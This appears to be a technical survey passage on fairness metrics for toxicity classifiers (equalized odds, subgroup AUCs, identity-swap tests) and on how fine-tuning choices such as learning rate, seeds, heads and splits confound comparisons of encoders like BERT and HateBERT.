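$$EO_{max} = \max\left(|\Delta_{TPR}|, |\Delta_{FPR}|\right), \qquad EO_{avg} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{TPR}| + |\Delta_{FPR}|\right).$$

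| | TPR, religion | TPR, other | Gap | FPR, religion | FPR, other | Gap | EO, maximum | EO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Encoder B | 0.85 | 0.78 | +0.07 | 0.20 | 0.04 | +0.16 | 0.16 | 0.115 |

Two classifiers with identical F1 scores thus have equalized odds gaps that differ by a factor of three. Baldini and colleagues use the maximum because it emphasises the larger discrepancy. The average makes B's gap look smaller. Studies do not always state which version they report.

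Either version drops the signs, which are worth keeping. Encoder A does a worse job on comments about religion in both respects: it misses more abuse and flags more harmless text. Encoder B catches more of the abuse aimed at religious people than it does elsewhere, but flags one in five harmless comments about religion, the pattern one would expect if the mere mention of religion raised the score. (With only 200 toxic comments about religion, chance could explain part of the true positive gaps.)

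Researchers can compare two rates by their ratio as well as their difference. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) distinguish a group's own score, its gap from the average and its ratio to the average. Here, the false positive rate for comments about religion is twice the rate for the other comments with encoder A and five times the rate with encoder B. The choice of comparison matters most when the rates are low. If a cautious classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless comments about Muslims and 0.2 percent of the rest, the gap is 0.8 percentage points, but people discussing Muslims have harmless comments flagged five times as often. Han and colleagues ask researchers to report the size of every group and class, the basic unit of measurement and how they combined the results, because each choice reflects a different idea of fairness.

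Studies also differ in which texts they compare. Baldini and colleagues compare texts that mention a topic with texts that don't. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compare marginalised groups with non-marginalised ones, for instance the average rate for comments about Black and Asian people with the rate for comments about white people. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the Jigsaw data and measured each trained model's gaps twice, first on the ordinary test comments and then on copies with the identity words exchanged, so that every group appeared in the same sentences with the same toxic share. On the copies, the true positive gap for gender was smaller for all three models. The gap for religion was larger for all three, rising from 0.030 to 0.160 with RoBERTa and from 0.027 to 0.062 with BERT, so two models that were nearly equal on the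 ordinary comments differed clearly on the copies.

### AUC and its group versions

A classifier produces a score $s(x)$ for each comment $x$, and the flags depend on where someone sets the threshold. AUC avoids the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment $x^+$ scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one $x^-$:

$$AUC = P\left(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\right).$$

Random scores give an ROC AUC of 0.5, and scoring every toxic comment above every non-toxic one gives 1. The share of toxic comments in the test set does not affect ROC AUC, because each pair it compares contains one toxic and one non-toxic comment.

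An overall AUC says little about a small group, whose comments appear in few of the pairs. Borkan and colleagues therefore split the test set into four parts: toxic and harmless comments from the group ($D_g^+$ and $D_g^-$) and toxic and harmless comments from the background, meaning everything else ($D^+$ and $D^-$). They then calculate three AUCs, each from a different pair of parts:

$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = P\left(s(D_g^+) > s(D_g^-)\right)$$
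$$\text{BPSN AUC} = P\left(s(D^+) > s(D_g^-)\right)$$
$$\text{BNSP AUC} = P\left(s(D_g^+) > s(D^-)\right)$$

A low subgroup AUC means that the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments poorly within the group. BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC falls when harmless comments about the group score higher than toxic comments about other things, which leads to false positives for the group. BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) AUC falls when toxic comments about the group score lower than harmless comments about other things, so abuse of the group goes unflagged.

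The flags in the example do not determine these values on their own, but they do if the scores in each of the four parts follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, Encoder A has a subgroup AUC of 0.92, a BPSN AUC of 0.93 and a BNSP AUC of 0.95, while Encoder B has 0.91, 0.87 and 0.98. The subgroup AUCs are almost equal, and B's problem appears in its lower BPSN AUC.

Jigsaw's early classifier had a far more extreme version of the same problem. Borkan and colleagues ran it on simple template sentences and found a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for sentences containing "homosexual", so it separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly within that group. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that in 57 percent of pairs, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored at least as high as a toxic sentence without it. Checking only performance within the group would have missed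 this problem.

The three AUCs miss some shifts. If harmless comments about a group score somewhat higher than other harmless comments, but still below all the toxic ones, every AUC stays near 1. Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap for this case. For harmless comments it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - P\left(s(D^-) > s(D_g^-)\right),$$

which is 0 when neither set tends to score higher and 0.5 when the group's comments always do. A second version does the same for toxic comments. In Jigsaw's later classifier the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" had risen to 0.91, but the gap for harmless sentences had only fallen from 0.50 to 0.45. The word still pushed harmless sentences up, only less often past the toxic ones. That makes no difference to a site that deletes comments above a well-placed threshold, but it still changes the order in a review queue sorted by score.

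With ten groups and three AUCs each, researchers usually want fewer numbers. Mathew and colleagues summarise each kind of AUC over the ten communities of HateXplain with a generalised mean,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $m_s$ is the AUC for community $s$ and $N$ the number of communities. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary mean, and a very negative one approaches the minimum. The 2019 Jigsaw competition used $p=-5$, according to Han and colleagues. For three groups with AUCs of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.70, the ordinary mean is 0.86 and the competition's version is 0.81. The worst group counts for more, but a reader still can't tell from 0.81 which group it was or how bad its result is.

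### What the threshold does

Most code flags a comment when its toxicity score exceeds 0.5, a convention that isn't necessarily right for a given encoder. Still assuming bell curves for encoders A and B, we can move each threshold down or up by half a standard deviation of the curves.

| Encoder and threshold | Toxic-class F1 | Gap in TPR | Gap in FPR | EO gap (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lower | 0.626 | −0.03 | +0.09 | 0.09 |
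| A, original | 0.722 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| A, higher | 0.710 | −0.06 | +0.02 | 0.06 |
| B, lower | 0.634 | +0.04 | +0.26 | 0.26 |
| B, original | 0.722 | +0.07 | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| B, higher | 0.707 | +0.10 | +0.08 | 0.10 |

Raising the threshold shrinks the false positive gap for both encoders and widens the true positive gap. For B, the false positive gap shrinks more than the true positive gap widens, and the equalized odds gap drops by more than a third while F1 falls by 0.015. For A, the equalized odds gap gets slightly worse. The encoders themselves don't change between rows, so a comparison at 0.5 partly reflects where 0.5 falls on each classifier's scale.

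Changing the threshold at which a classifier flags text as toxic can narrow or widen group gaps. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tested several moderation services at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the minimum recommended for Perspective, Jigsaw's public classifier. It measured demographic parity, the difference between groups in the share of texts flagged. Raising the threshold narrowed the gap for Perspective but widened it for Google's language service. Baldini and colleagues also found that the threshold can considerably change equalized odds, accuracy and balanced accuracy. Tuning the threshold alone gave them some useful compromises between fairness and accuracy on Civil Comments but did not work well on HateXplain.

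Tuning the decision threshold can affect F1 more than changing the model does. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) found this in a task of detecting which values a text expresses. A single threshold tuned on validation data raised DeBERTa's macro F1 from 0.282 to 0.317 in all three training runs. That task has many rare labels, so the gain may well be smaller in two-class toxicity detection. Still, tuning the threshold for one encoder and leaving it at 0.5 for another confounds the comparison between them.

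AUC does not depend on a threshold, but a platform eventually has to choose one. On ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues measured an AUC of 82.9 percent for Perspective, which means it ranked toxic statements above harmless ones fairly well. At the threshold they applied, it wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless statements and missed 75.4 percent of the toxic ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the toxic statements. The AUC does not show the high miss rate, and the error rates alone understate how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless statements.

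Adjusting a threshold shared by all groups does not always close a gap in how often their texts are flagged. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a widely used BERT classifier fine-tuned on Jigsaw's earlier toxic comment data, on 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. A statistical model had assigned the dialects. At every threshold between the two extremes, toxic-bert flagged a larger share of the African-American English tweets. Ghimire calls the share flagged the false positive rate, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so the result is better read as a gap in how often the classifier flags each dialect.

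### Small gaps from a classifier that has learned little

As a further example, a third classifier, C, flags 26 of the 200 toxic comments about religion and 88 of the 800 harmless ones. Among the other comments, it flags 120 of the 1,000 toxic ones and 800 of the 8,000 harmless ones. Its true positive rate is 0.13 for comments about religion and 0.12 for the others, and its false positive rates are 0.11 and 0.10. Both gaps are 0.01, so its equalized odds gap is a fifth of encoder A's. But C misses 88 percent of the toxic comments, and it has a toxic-class F1 of 0.13 and a balanced accuracy of 0.51.

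If a classifier flags comments at random with probability $\alpha$, all four rates equal $\alpha$ and both gaps are zero, apart from random variation. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) proves that, with enough data, random labels almost surely satisfy demographic parity. A classifier that flags very few comments also has small gaps, because if no group's rates exceed 0.02, no gap can exceed 0.02. Fine-tuned encoders sometimes perform near chance, and a table that lists only gaps would rank them at the top.

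Poor performance doesn't guarantee small gaps. A classifier that flagged every comment about religion and nothing else couldn't distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments within either group, and its equalized odds gap would be 1, the largest possible.

A developer can also close a gap by making the classifier worse for the group it already serves better. For encoder A, the developer could replace its decisions on 13 percent of the comments that don't mention religion with weighted coin tosses. Comments that don't mention religion then have a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the same as comments about religion. The equalized odds gap falls to zero, but the toxic-class F1 drops from 0.72 to 0.60 and the classifier treats comments about religion no better than before. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) raises this objection to randomised fairness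 methods in general, arguing that the disadvantaged group gains nothing and the other group would strongly prefer the original classifier.

So a gap needs a performance figure beside it, measured on the same comments with the same threshold. Han and colleagues describe a way to combine the two, the distance from a perfect result:

$$d = \sqrt{(1 - \text{performance})^2 + (1 - \text{fairness})^2}.$$

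With macro F1 as performance and one minus the equalized odds gap as fairness, $d$ is 0.17 for encoder A, 0.23 for B and 0.49 for C, which ranks C last, as it should. But the formula gives a point of macro F1 the same importance as a point of equalized odds, and few moderators would choose that weighting deliberately. Rankings also depend on the rule for selecting a model. Han and colleagues compared four methods of reducing bias in a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies, using seven rules to select each method's best version. Every method came out on top under at least one rule. Plotting performance against the gap for each encoder is less compact than a single score, but it makes the trade-off easier to debate.

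### Swapping the identity word

Group gaps are calculated from different comments for each group, so they mix the effect of the identity word with other differences between the comments. The counterfactual test isolates the word's effect by swapping identity words in a fixed sentence. In Ghimire's example, toxic-bert scores "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence with "Muslim" at 0.90. A site with a threshold of 0.70 would remove only the second.

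Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, turn this into a number for each text. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicts for $x$, and let $x^{(g')}$ be the same text rewritten to refer to another group $g'$ from the set $G'$ of other groups. Then

$$IU(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{g' \in G'} f\left(x^{(g')}\right) \right|,$$

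and the average over a dataset is the swap score. For the sentence about the gun, with Muslims as the only other group, it is 0.22. Taking the absolute value loses the direction, so a tester who wants to know which group fares worse should keep the signed difference too.

Hartmann and colleagues give two reasons for using this test alongside group gaps: it does not require correct toxicity labels, and it does not assume that the comments about each group are equally difficult. It does assume that the two versions of a sentence mean the same thing and that the identity word does not interact with the rest of the sentence, and these assumptions easily fail. For example, Ashktorab and colleagues showed practitioners the sentence "real americans? you mean white men, right?", with "gay" and "latino" as alternatives to "white". Replacing "white" with "gay" turns a criticism of nativism into something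 hard to interpret, and a classifier could reasonably score the two differently.

Hartmann and colleagues used 34 neutral pairs of terms in mostly short sentences. They tested 25,738 sentence pairs made from templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. Toxicity scores were higher for most minority terms than for the matching majority term, most consistently for LGBTQIA+ people. The word "gay" added 0.24 to the score on average. Differences were larger on harmless sentences, so a test on toxic sentences alone would have understated the bias. The larger differences make sense because abusive sentences already score close to 1 and have little room to rise.

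A classifier can pass the swap test and still have large group gaps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments that mention Black or white people, with and without added copies of the training comments in which the identities were exchanged. Adding the copies reduced the average swap score from 3.17 to 0.50 on a scale of 0 to 100. However, the gap in false positive rate between the two groups rose from 0.5 to 5.9 percentage points, and the gap in the share of toxic comments missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points. The classifier had learned from the copies to disregard the identity word, but comments about the two groups presumably differ in other ways too, such as topic and vocabulary. The swap test can't detect those differences, which is a reason to measure group gaps as well.

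### When the criteria conflict

Besides equal error rates, people commonly ask for two other kinds of equality. Demographic parity asks that the classifier flag the same share of each group's comments. Equal precision asks that a flag be equally trustworthy whichever group the comment concerns. Ashktorab and colleagues list the incompatibility of such criteria among the known limits of group fairness, and for toxicity it follows from a line of algebra. If a share $p$ of a group's comments is toxic, then

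$$\text{share flagged} = p\,TPR + (1-p)\,FPR, \qquad \frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{TPR}{FPR}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $P$ is again precision. Two groups with the same true and false positive rates but different values of $p$ will differ in both quantities, unless the classifier makes no false positives, which equalises precision, or is no better than chance, which equalises the share flagged.

In Civil Comments, 28 percent of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8 percent of all comments. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 for both has an equalized odds gap of zero. It flags 26 percent of the comments about homosexuality, with a precision of 0.86, and 11 percent of all comments, with a precision of 0.58. Equalizing precision at 0.58 without changing the true positive rates would raise the false positive rate for comments about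 homosexuality to 0.22, so more than a fifth of the harmless ones would be wrongly flagged. Aiming for equal precision could therefore cause the wrongful flagging that the audit was meant to prevent.

This conflict does not arise if the same proportion of texts is toxic for every group, and it is mild if the proportions are close. It is worst in datasets collected from hate sites, where some groups appear almost only as targets.

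Baldini and colleagues chose equalized odds partly because, unlike demographic parity, it allows the groups to differ in how often their comments are toxic. A perfect classifier would flag 28 percent of the comments about homosexuality and 8 percent of the rest, so an auditor using demographic parity would record a gap of 20 points. Demographic parity is still useful where nobody trusts the toxicity labels, as with tweets in African-American English, because it doesn't use them. For comparing encoders on a labelled dataset, the signed gaps in the two error rates, the F1 scores and the threshold rule are more informative if the labels are sound.

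## Fine-tuning encoders on equal terms: how setup choices move F1

Suppose a developer replaces BERT with HateBERT and macro F1 rises by two points. The developer can attribute the gain to HateBERT only if nothing else in the training could have caused it. But F1 also depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs, which layers are trained, the classification head, the length at which long comments are truncated, and the rule for selecting the final checkpoint. Several of these choices can change F1 more than switching encoders does.

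Published scores rarely come with enough detail to separate the effect of the encoder from that of the setup. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech detection on Nigerian Twitter, names hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) as a possible cause of differences between encoders, and notes that researchers rarely publish them. Mon Gomis and colleagues list earlier results on one hate speech collection, including one team's F1 of 96 percent with a retrained BERT and another's accuracy of 83.8 percent with a fine-tuned BERT. Because both the measures and the setups differ, these two scores are almost useless for comparing the encoders.

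### Learning rate and warm-up

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. The pretrained encoder needs only small corrections, while the head starts from random weights and needs larger changes. Devlin and colleagues' range of 0.00002 to 0.00005 suits the encoder. A much higher rate can overwrite the pretrained weights early in training, and the classifier may end up giving every comment the same label.

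A collapse of this kind leaves a recognisable score. If a classifier always predicts a class that makes up a share $m$ of the test texts, its precision for that class is $m$ and its recall is 1, while the other class has an F1 of 0. So

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2m}{1+m} + 0\right) = \frac{m}{1+m},$$

which is 0.333 on a balanced test set and 0.351 when one class makes up 54 percent. Khurana and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders at 0.00005. On a dataset that is 54 percent hateful, one random seed ended at a macro F1 of about 0.35 while the others scored around 0.8. That run almost certainly collapsed, at a learning rate most people would call normal.

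Researchers outside abuse detection have also studied variation between fine-tuning runs. Dodge and colleagues (2020) examined weight initialisations, data orders and early stopping in fine-tuned language models, and Mosbach and colleagues (2021) examined the stability of fine-tuning BERT. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites both. *Persuasion Index* (2026) still found such variation when it fine-tuned RoBERTa ten times on each of several collections of persuasive text, changing only the seed. On one collection, F1 averaged 0.690 with a standard deviation of 0.156, and on another, one run identified no positive texts.

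Warm-up is the usual protection. The learning rate climbs from zero to its maximum over the first part of training and then falls back in a straight line. With $T$ steps in total and a warm-up share $w$, the rate at step $t$ is

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\cdot\frac{t}{wT} \;\text{ for } t \le wT, \qquad \eta_t = \eta_{\max}\cdot\frac{T-t}{T-wT} \;\text{ afterwards.}$$

Early gradients come from a classification head that is still barely trained, and warm-up keeps them from doing much damage to the encoder. Training on 10,000 comments for three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 16 takes 1,875 steps, so a 10 percent warm-up covers the first 188.

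Some developers fix the number of warm-up steps instead of the share of training spent on warm-up, so the schedule changes from one dataset to the next. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) ran a ten-trial search on one abuse dataset, then used the resulting learning rate of 0.00002 and 500 warm-up steps on all its datasets. With the same batch size of 16, 500 steps would be two whole epochs on a dataset of 4,000 training texts. The search allowed at most 500 warm-up steps, so a longer warm-up might have done better.

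### Epochs, early stopping and the version to keep

Too few epochs leave the classifier undertrained, and too many let it memorise individual comments, including mislabelled ones. *Bangla Hate Speech Classification with Fine-tuned Transformer Models* (2025) compares mBERT, XLM-R, DistilBERT and BanglaBERT after two epochs because of limited computing power, and predicts that longer training would help. If the four encoders learn at different speeds, their ranking after two epochs partly reflects how fast they learn.

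*An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (2026) reports training for up to 15 epochs on Facebook comments, which is relatively long. The loss for its best encoder, MuRIL, which Google built for Indian languages, levelled off at about the tenth epoch.

Early stopping ends training when the score on held-out validation data stops improving. A related practice is to save a copy of the classifier after each epoch and keep the best one, which requires choosing a metric to define "best". F1 counts a wrong decision the same however confident the classifier was. The loss, $-\log p$, depends on the probability $p$ given to the right label, so it is 0.92 for an error where $p$ is 0.4 and 4.6 where $p$ is 0.01. A classifier's F1 can therefore improve while its loss gets worse, if it makes fewer mistakes but is more confident in them.

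Khurana and colleagues kept the copy of each model with the highest validation macro F1, except where its loss was more than 0.1 above that of a copy that scored nearly as well. The exception is sensible, but in a comparison of encoders, the judgement it allows could favour one of them. They also trained fBERT (a BERT further pretrained on offensive posts) for three epochs and RoBERTa for ten, with different warm-up and weight decay. They were studying datasets and said they did not mean to compare the encoders. A ranking based on their two scores would reflect differences in training setup as much as differences between the encoders.

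### Seeds, layers and heads: the Masud experiments

In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained several thousand classifiers to find out how much such choices matter. They used seven English datasets. Waseem, Davidson, Founta and OLID come from Twitter, Dynabench contains texts that people wrote for the dataset, and HateXplain and ToxiGen were described earlier. The encoders were BERT, HateBERT, BERTweet, mBERT and, only in the pretraining experiments, RoBERTa. They tested three classification heads: a single layer, two layers with 128 units between them, and two layers with 512 units and dropout (randomly switching off some units during training). They trained each head with three random seeds. Every run lasted two epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001 except in one experiment that also tried 0.01 and 0.1.

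Google has published 25 copies of BERT with the same architecture and training text but different random starting weights and data order. Masud and colleagues froze five of these copies and trained only the classification head on each, using three random seeds for the head, which gave 15 runs per dataset.

| Dataset | Test texts | Lowest macro F1 | Highest macro F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
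| OLID | 860 | 0.647 | 0.731 | 0.084 |
| Waseem | 2,701 | 0.675 | 0.731 | 0.056 |
| HateXplain | 5,024 | 0.630 | 0.680 | 0.050 |
| Davidson | 6,196 | 0.745 | 0.792 | 0.047 |
| Dynabench | 10,286 | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.035 |
| Founta | 14,798 | 0.872 | 0.888 | 0.016 |
| ToxiGen | 62,738 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.004 |

The range of F1 scores shrinks with each increase in test set size. On a small test set, a few dozen posts are enough to change the score. Most of the larger collections also have more training texts, which reduces random variation.

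Most of the variation in F1 came from the choice of pretrained BERT copy. On OLID, changing the copy with the head seed fixed moved macro F1 by as much as 8.4 points, while changing the head seed with the copy fixed moved it by at most 3.3. The BERT that a developer downloads is one of many sets of weights the same training recipe could have produced. Comparing it with RoBERTa therefore compares two particular sets of weights, and is weaker evidence about the recipes than people tend to assume.

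The significance tests in this experiment are weak evidence. Masud and colleagues tested whether the lowest and highest runs for each dataset differed. They report a significant difference for five of the seven datasets, though their table marks six. But the highest and lowest of 15 runs lie far apart even when runs differ only by chance, by about 3.5 standard deviations on average if the runs are normally distributed. The range is more useful for estimating how much runs vary. For OLID, dividing it by 3.5 gives a standard deviation of about 0.024, so two ordinary runs would typically differ by close to three points.

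In the second group of experiments, Masud and colleagues trained a single encoder layer along with the head and froze the rest. They placed the head directly on top of the trainable layer, so the layers above it were not used. Each encoder had 36 runs per dataset, one for each combination of 12 layers and three seeds. BERTweet's macro F1 on HateXplain ranged from 0.586 to 0.770, which looks like a very large effect of the choice of layer.

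But most of that 18-point range probably comes from one run that went wrong. The lowest score (layer 6) and the highest (layer 9) came from the same head seed. Layer 6 scored at least 0.717 under one of the other two seeds and at least 0.691 under the other. Layer 5 was the worst choice under one seed and the best under another.

The result for mBERT is more consistent. Its best layer fell between layers 2 and 7 (numbered from 0 to 11) in 20 of 21 combinations of dataset and seed, compared with 9 of 21 for BERT. Masud and colleagues suggest that mBERT's upper layers have to handle all its languages at once, and they advise anyone fine-tuning mBERT for multilingual or non-English hate speech to start with the middle layers trainable. However, all their data were English, and a classification head placed on layer 4 also takes that layer's output as its input, so the finding may be as much about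 which layer's output to use as about which layers to train.

They also trained groups of three or nine layers, but many runs failed because the learning rate was 0.001, 20 times the top of Devlin and colleagues' range. Almost every run on ToxiGen, which is half toxic, scored exactly 0.333, and many runs on Davidson, where 83 percent of the tweets are hateful or offensive, scored 0.454. The formula above gives these scores for classifiers that have collapsed to predicting one class. Almost no runs collapsed on Waseem, the smallest dataset, perhaps because two epochs there take only 760 steps, compared with about 17,600 on ToxiGen. The comparison of layer groups is hard to interpret on datasets where so many runs failed.

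**Heads.** Masud and colleagues froze the encoder again to compare heads. The first six rows below are means over three head seeds, and the last three give each encoder's best result with one layer unfrozen.

| Setup | Davidson | Founta | OLID | HateXplain | Dynabench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT frozen, single-layer head | 0.773 | 0.891 | 0.662 | 0.671 | 0.656 |
| BERT frozen, 512-unit head | 0.787 | 0.892 | 0.690 | 0.684 | 0.673 |
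| HateBERT frozen, single-layer head | 0.821 | 0.883 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.684 |
| HateBERT frozen, 512-unit head | 0.837 | 0.888 | 0.727 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| BERTweet frozen, single-layer head | 0.644 | 0.860 | 0.459 | 0.621 | 0.594 |
| BERTweet frozen, 512-unit head | 0.786 | 0.873 | 0.607 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| BERT, best single trained layer | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.802 | 0.766 | 0.756 |
| HateBERT, best single trained layer | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.806 | 0.766 | 0.770 |
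| BERTweet, best single trained layer | 0.935 | 0.930 | 0.817 | 0.770 | 0.783 |

Masud and colleagues conclude that plain BERT with a larger head can match HateBERT, and question whether specialised encoders are worthwhile. The table supports this in several cases, since BERT with the large head beats HateBERT with the small one on Founta and OLID. But when both encoders have the large head, HateBERT leads on four of the five datasets, by between 2.7 and 5 points, so the claim partly depends on comparing encoders with different heads.

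With every layer frozen, BERTweet was the worst of the three encoders on almost every dataset, by as much as 20 points. With the same pretrained weights but one layer trainable, it was the best on all five, though only by a point or so. Masud and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports HateBERT also report BERTweet. A likely reason for the reversal is that BERTweet follows RoBERTa's pretraining procedure, which omits the next-sentence task that trains BERT's classification token. A frozen BERTweet may therefore give the classification head a poor summary vector, which a little training improves.

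### What carries over to ordinary fine-tuning

Most developers train all the layers at a learning rate near 0.00002, a setup Masud and colleagues did not try. Their estimates of the seed effect and of the benefit from larger heads therefore don't transfer directly. A larger head helps more when the encoder is frozen, because the head is then the only part that can learn, and it adds less when 110 million encoder weights can also adapt.

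In *A Comparative Study of Using Pre-trained Language Models for Toxic Comment Classification*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) found, by contrast, that the simplest head worked best. They put a single linear layer, a convolutional network or a recurrent network on top of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM, an older multilingual encoder. They trained every layer at a learning rate of 0.00005 for three epochs and tested each combination on four datasets. The linear layer had the best macro F1 in all twelve comparisons. The largest difference was for RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments, where macro F1 was 0.651 with the linear layer and 0.466 with the convolutional head. Zhao and colleagues think the complex heads may dilute what the encoder learned. Large, randomly initialized heads may also need more than three epochs at such a low rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that each architecture could have its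 own best settings, which they did not look for.

Two other findings by Masud and colleagues also depend on frozen encoders. They tested RoBERTa at 84 stages of its pretraining, found that hate speech detection peaked at about the second stage and then got worse, and suggested that full pretraining may be unnecessary. But on Davidson with the small head, stage 2 beat stage 3 by 20 points at a learning rate of 0.001, by 5 points at 0.01, and not at all at 0.1. Stage 3's score rose from 0.547 to 0.760 when the learning rate increased tenfold, so part of the early peak probably reflects heads that had not finished learning.

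Newer pretraining text clearly helped on only three of the seven datasets. The gain on Founta was 25 points. Masud and colleagues suspect that the newer models were pretrained on those tweets, but a failed run of the older model would produce the same gap.

HateBERT has only a modest advantage over BERT when all layers are trained. *HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2021) reported that it beat BERT on all three datasets tested, which cover offensive language, abuse and hate speech. Later comparisons are closer. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, Dankers and Titov, 2023) fine-tuned BERT, HateBERT and RoBERTa on Reddit comments and reported hateful-class F1 scores of 82.0, 82.3 and 82.2, with standard errors of about half a point. On HateXplain, BERT and HateBERT were a quarter of a point apart. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit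 Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) reports results from four seeds per encoder under a specialised training method. BERT led by 0.783 to 0.764 on a corpus of implicit hate speech, and HateBERT led by 0.844 to 0.841 on Social Bias Frames. These results suggest that extra pretraining on abusive text adds a point or two at best and sometimes lowers the score.

A developer can give any encoder extra pretraining before fine-tuning it. Zhao and colleagues did this by continuing the masked-word training of BERT and RoBERTa on the text of the training comments, without the labels. Without this step, BERT led RoBERTa by 3.6 points of macro F1 on 15,000 Facebook comments. After ten epochs of it, RoBERTa led by 1.6 points.

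### What the classifier reads

Every setup cuts off text beyond a maximum length. If a comment opens politely and ends with a slur, a short limit can remove the slur and leave a harmless text labelled toxic in the training data. Zhao and colleagues cut comments at 100 tokens, and the Urdu study got better results at 128 tokens than at 64. Because the limit is counted in tokens, the cut can fall at different points for different encoders. BERTweet's vocabulary comes from tweets and will usually need fewer tokens for slang than BERT's, so a limit of 64 may keep a whole comment for BERTweet but cut off its end for BERT.

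Preprocessing can also make a comparison unequal. Masud and colleagues replaced links and user names with placeholders and deleted emoji and punctuation for all encoders. BERTweet learned emoji as words, so deleting them keeps it from using that knowledge, and emoji carry a good deal of the hostility in short posts. An equal comparison starts from the same raw comments and prepares them for each encoder the way its makers did.

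### Class weighting

When only 8 percent of the comments are toxic, many developers multiply the loss on toxic examples so that the classifier pays more attention to them. Suppose the true probability that a comment is toxic is $p$, and the loss has weight $w_1$ on toxic and $w_0$ on non-toxic examples. The score that minimises the weighted loss is

$$q = \frac{w_1 p}{w_1 p + w_0 (1-p)},$$

and $q$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p$ exceeds $w_0/(w_0+w_1)$. With weights inversely proportional to the class sizes, which is a common choice, that point is 0.08. So a weighted classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags roughly the comments that an unweighted one would flag with a threshold of 0.08. In practice weighting also changes what the network learns along the way, so the match is only approximate. But it means that a study with weighting for one encoder and not for the other has given them different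 thresholds, and both F1 and the group gaps will move for that reason alone.

Weighting can't fully reproduce the effect of changing the mix of the training data. When Khurana and colleagues cut the hateful examples in one training set from 17,740 to 1,687 and kept all 15,184 harmless ones, results on other datasets were clearly worse. A training set shrunk to 14,000 texts with a near-even balance did almost as well as the original.

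### The data split

Most studies randomly split a dataset into training, development and test texts. Masud and colleagues drew their own random split for six of their seven datasets, and Khurana and colleagues did the same where no official split existed. Scores from different random splits are not strictly comparable, and label choices also make scores harder to compare. Züfle and colleagues report a macro F1 of about 0.66 for BERT on HateXplain with its three original classes. Masud and colleagues got up to 0.783 for BERT after merging the hateful and offensive posts, which makes the task easier.

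A split can also be hard by design. Züfle and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder, clustered the texts by their encoder vectors, and put whole clusters into the test set while keeping the class proportions equal. In the harder of their two versions, the test clusters lay far from everything in the training set. The F1 for hateful Reddit comments, about 82 on random splits for all four encoders tested, fell mostly to between 0 and 25. The difference between BERT and HateBERT on the random split, a third of a point, looks unimportant next to that drop. F1 on real comments from a new forum or a new year probably falls somewhere between the random-split and hard-split results.

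### Same settings or same effort

One of two common ways to compare encoders fairly is to give them all identical settings. *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (2025) trained nine models, including BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, for four epochs at a learning rate of 0.00003, and described the shared settings as a matter of fair comparison. *xList-Hate* (2026) also uses one set of hyperparameters for all its models. This approach takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. However, any single setting suits some encoders better than others, and the person who picked it may not know which.

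The Urdu study, which searched over eight hyperparameters for each of four encoders, shows how much setup choices can matter. When both encoders used MuRIL's best settings for batch size, learning rate, dropout and weight decay, MuRIL reached a macro F1 of 87.06 and Twhin-BERT, an encoder pretrained on tweets, reached 85.85, a gap of 1.21 points. When Twhin-BERT used its own best settings, MuRIL's lead shrank to 0.14 points, or about two comments out of 1,521. Within each encoder, F1 varied by 1.0 to 1.6 points across the four best settings.

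The second idea, equal tuning effort, would give each encoder its own best settings from a search of the same size. Even the Urdu study is not a clean example, because a full grid over its stated ranges would take more than a million training runs per encoder, so the search must have covered only part of it. The scores it lists for the competing settings also come from the test set, which inflates the winners' scores. Still, the best settings for all four encoders were similar, and all included a learning rate of 0.00001, so shared settings may do only moderate harm when encoders are similar in size and type.

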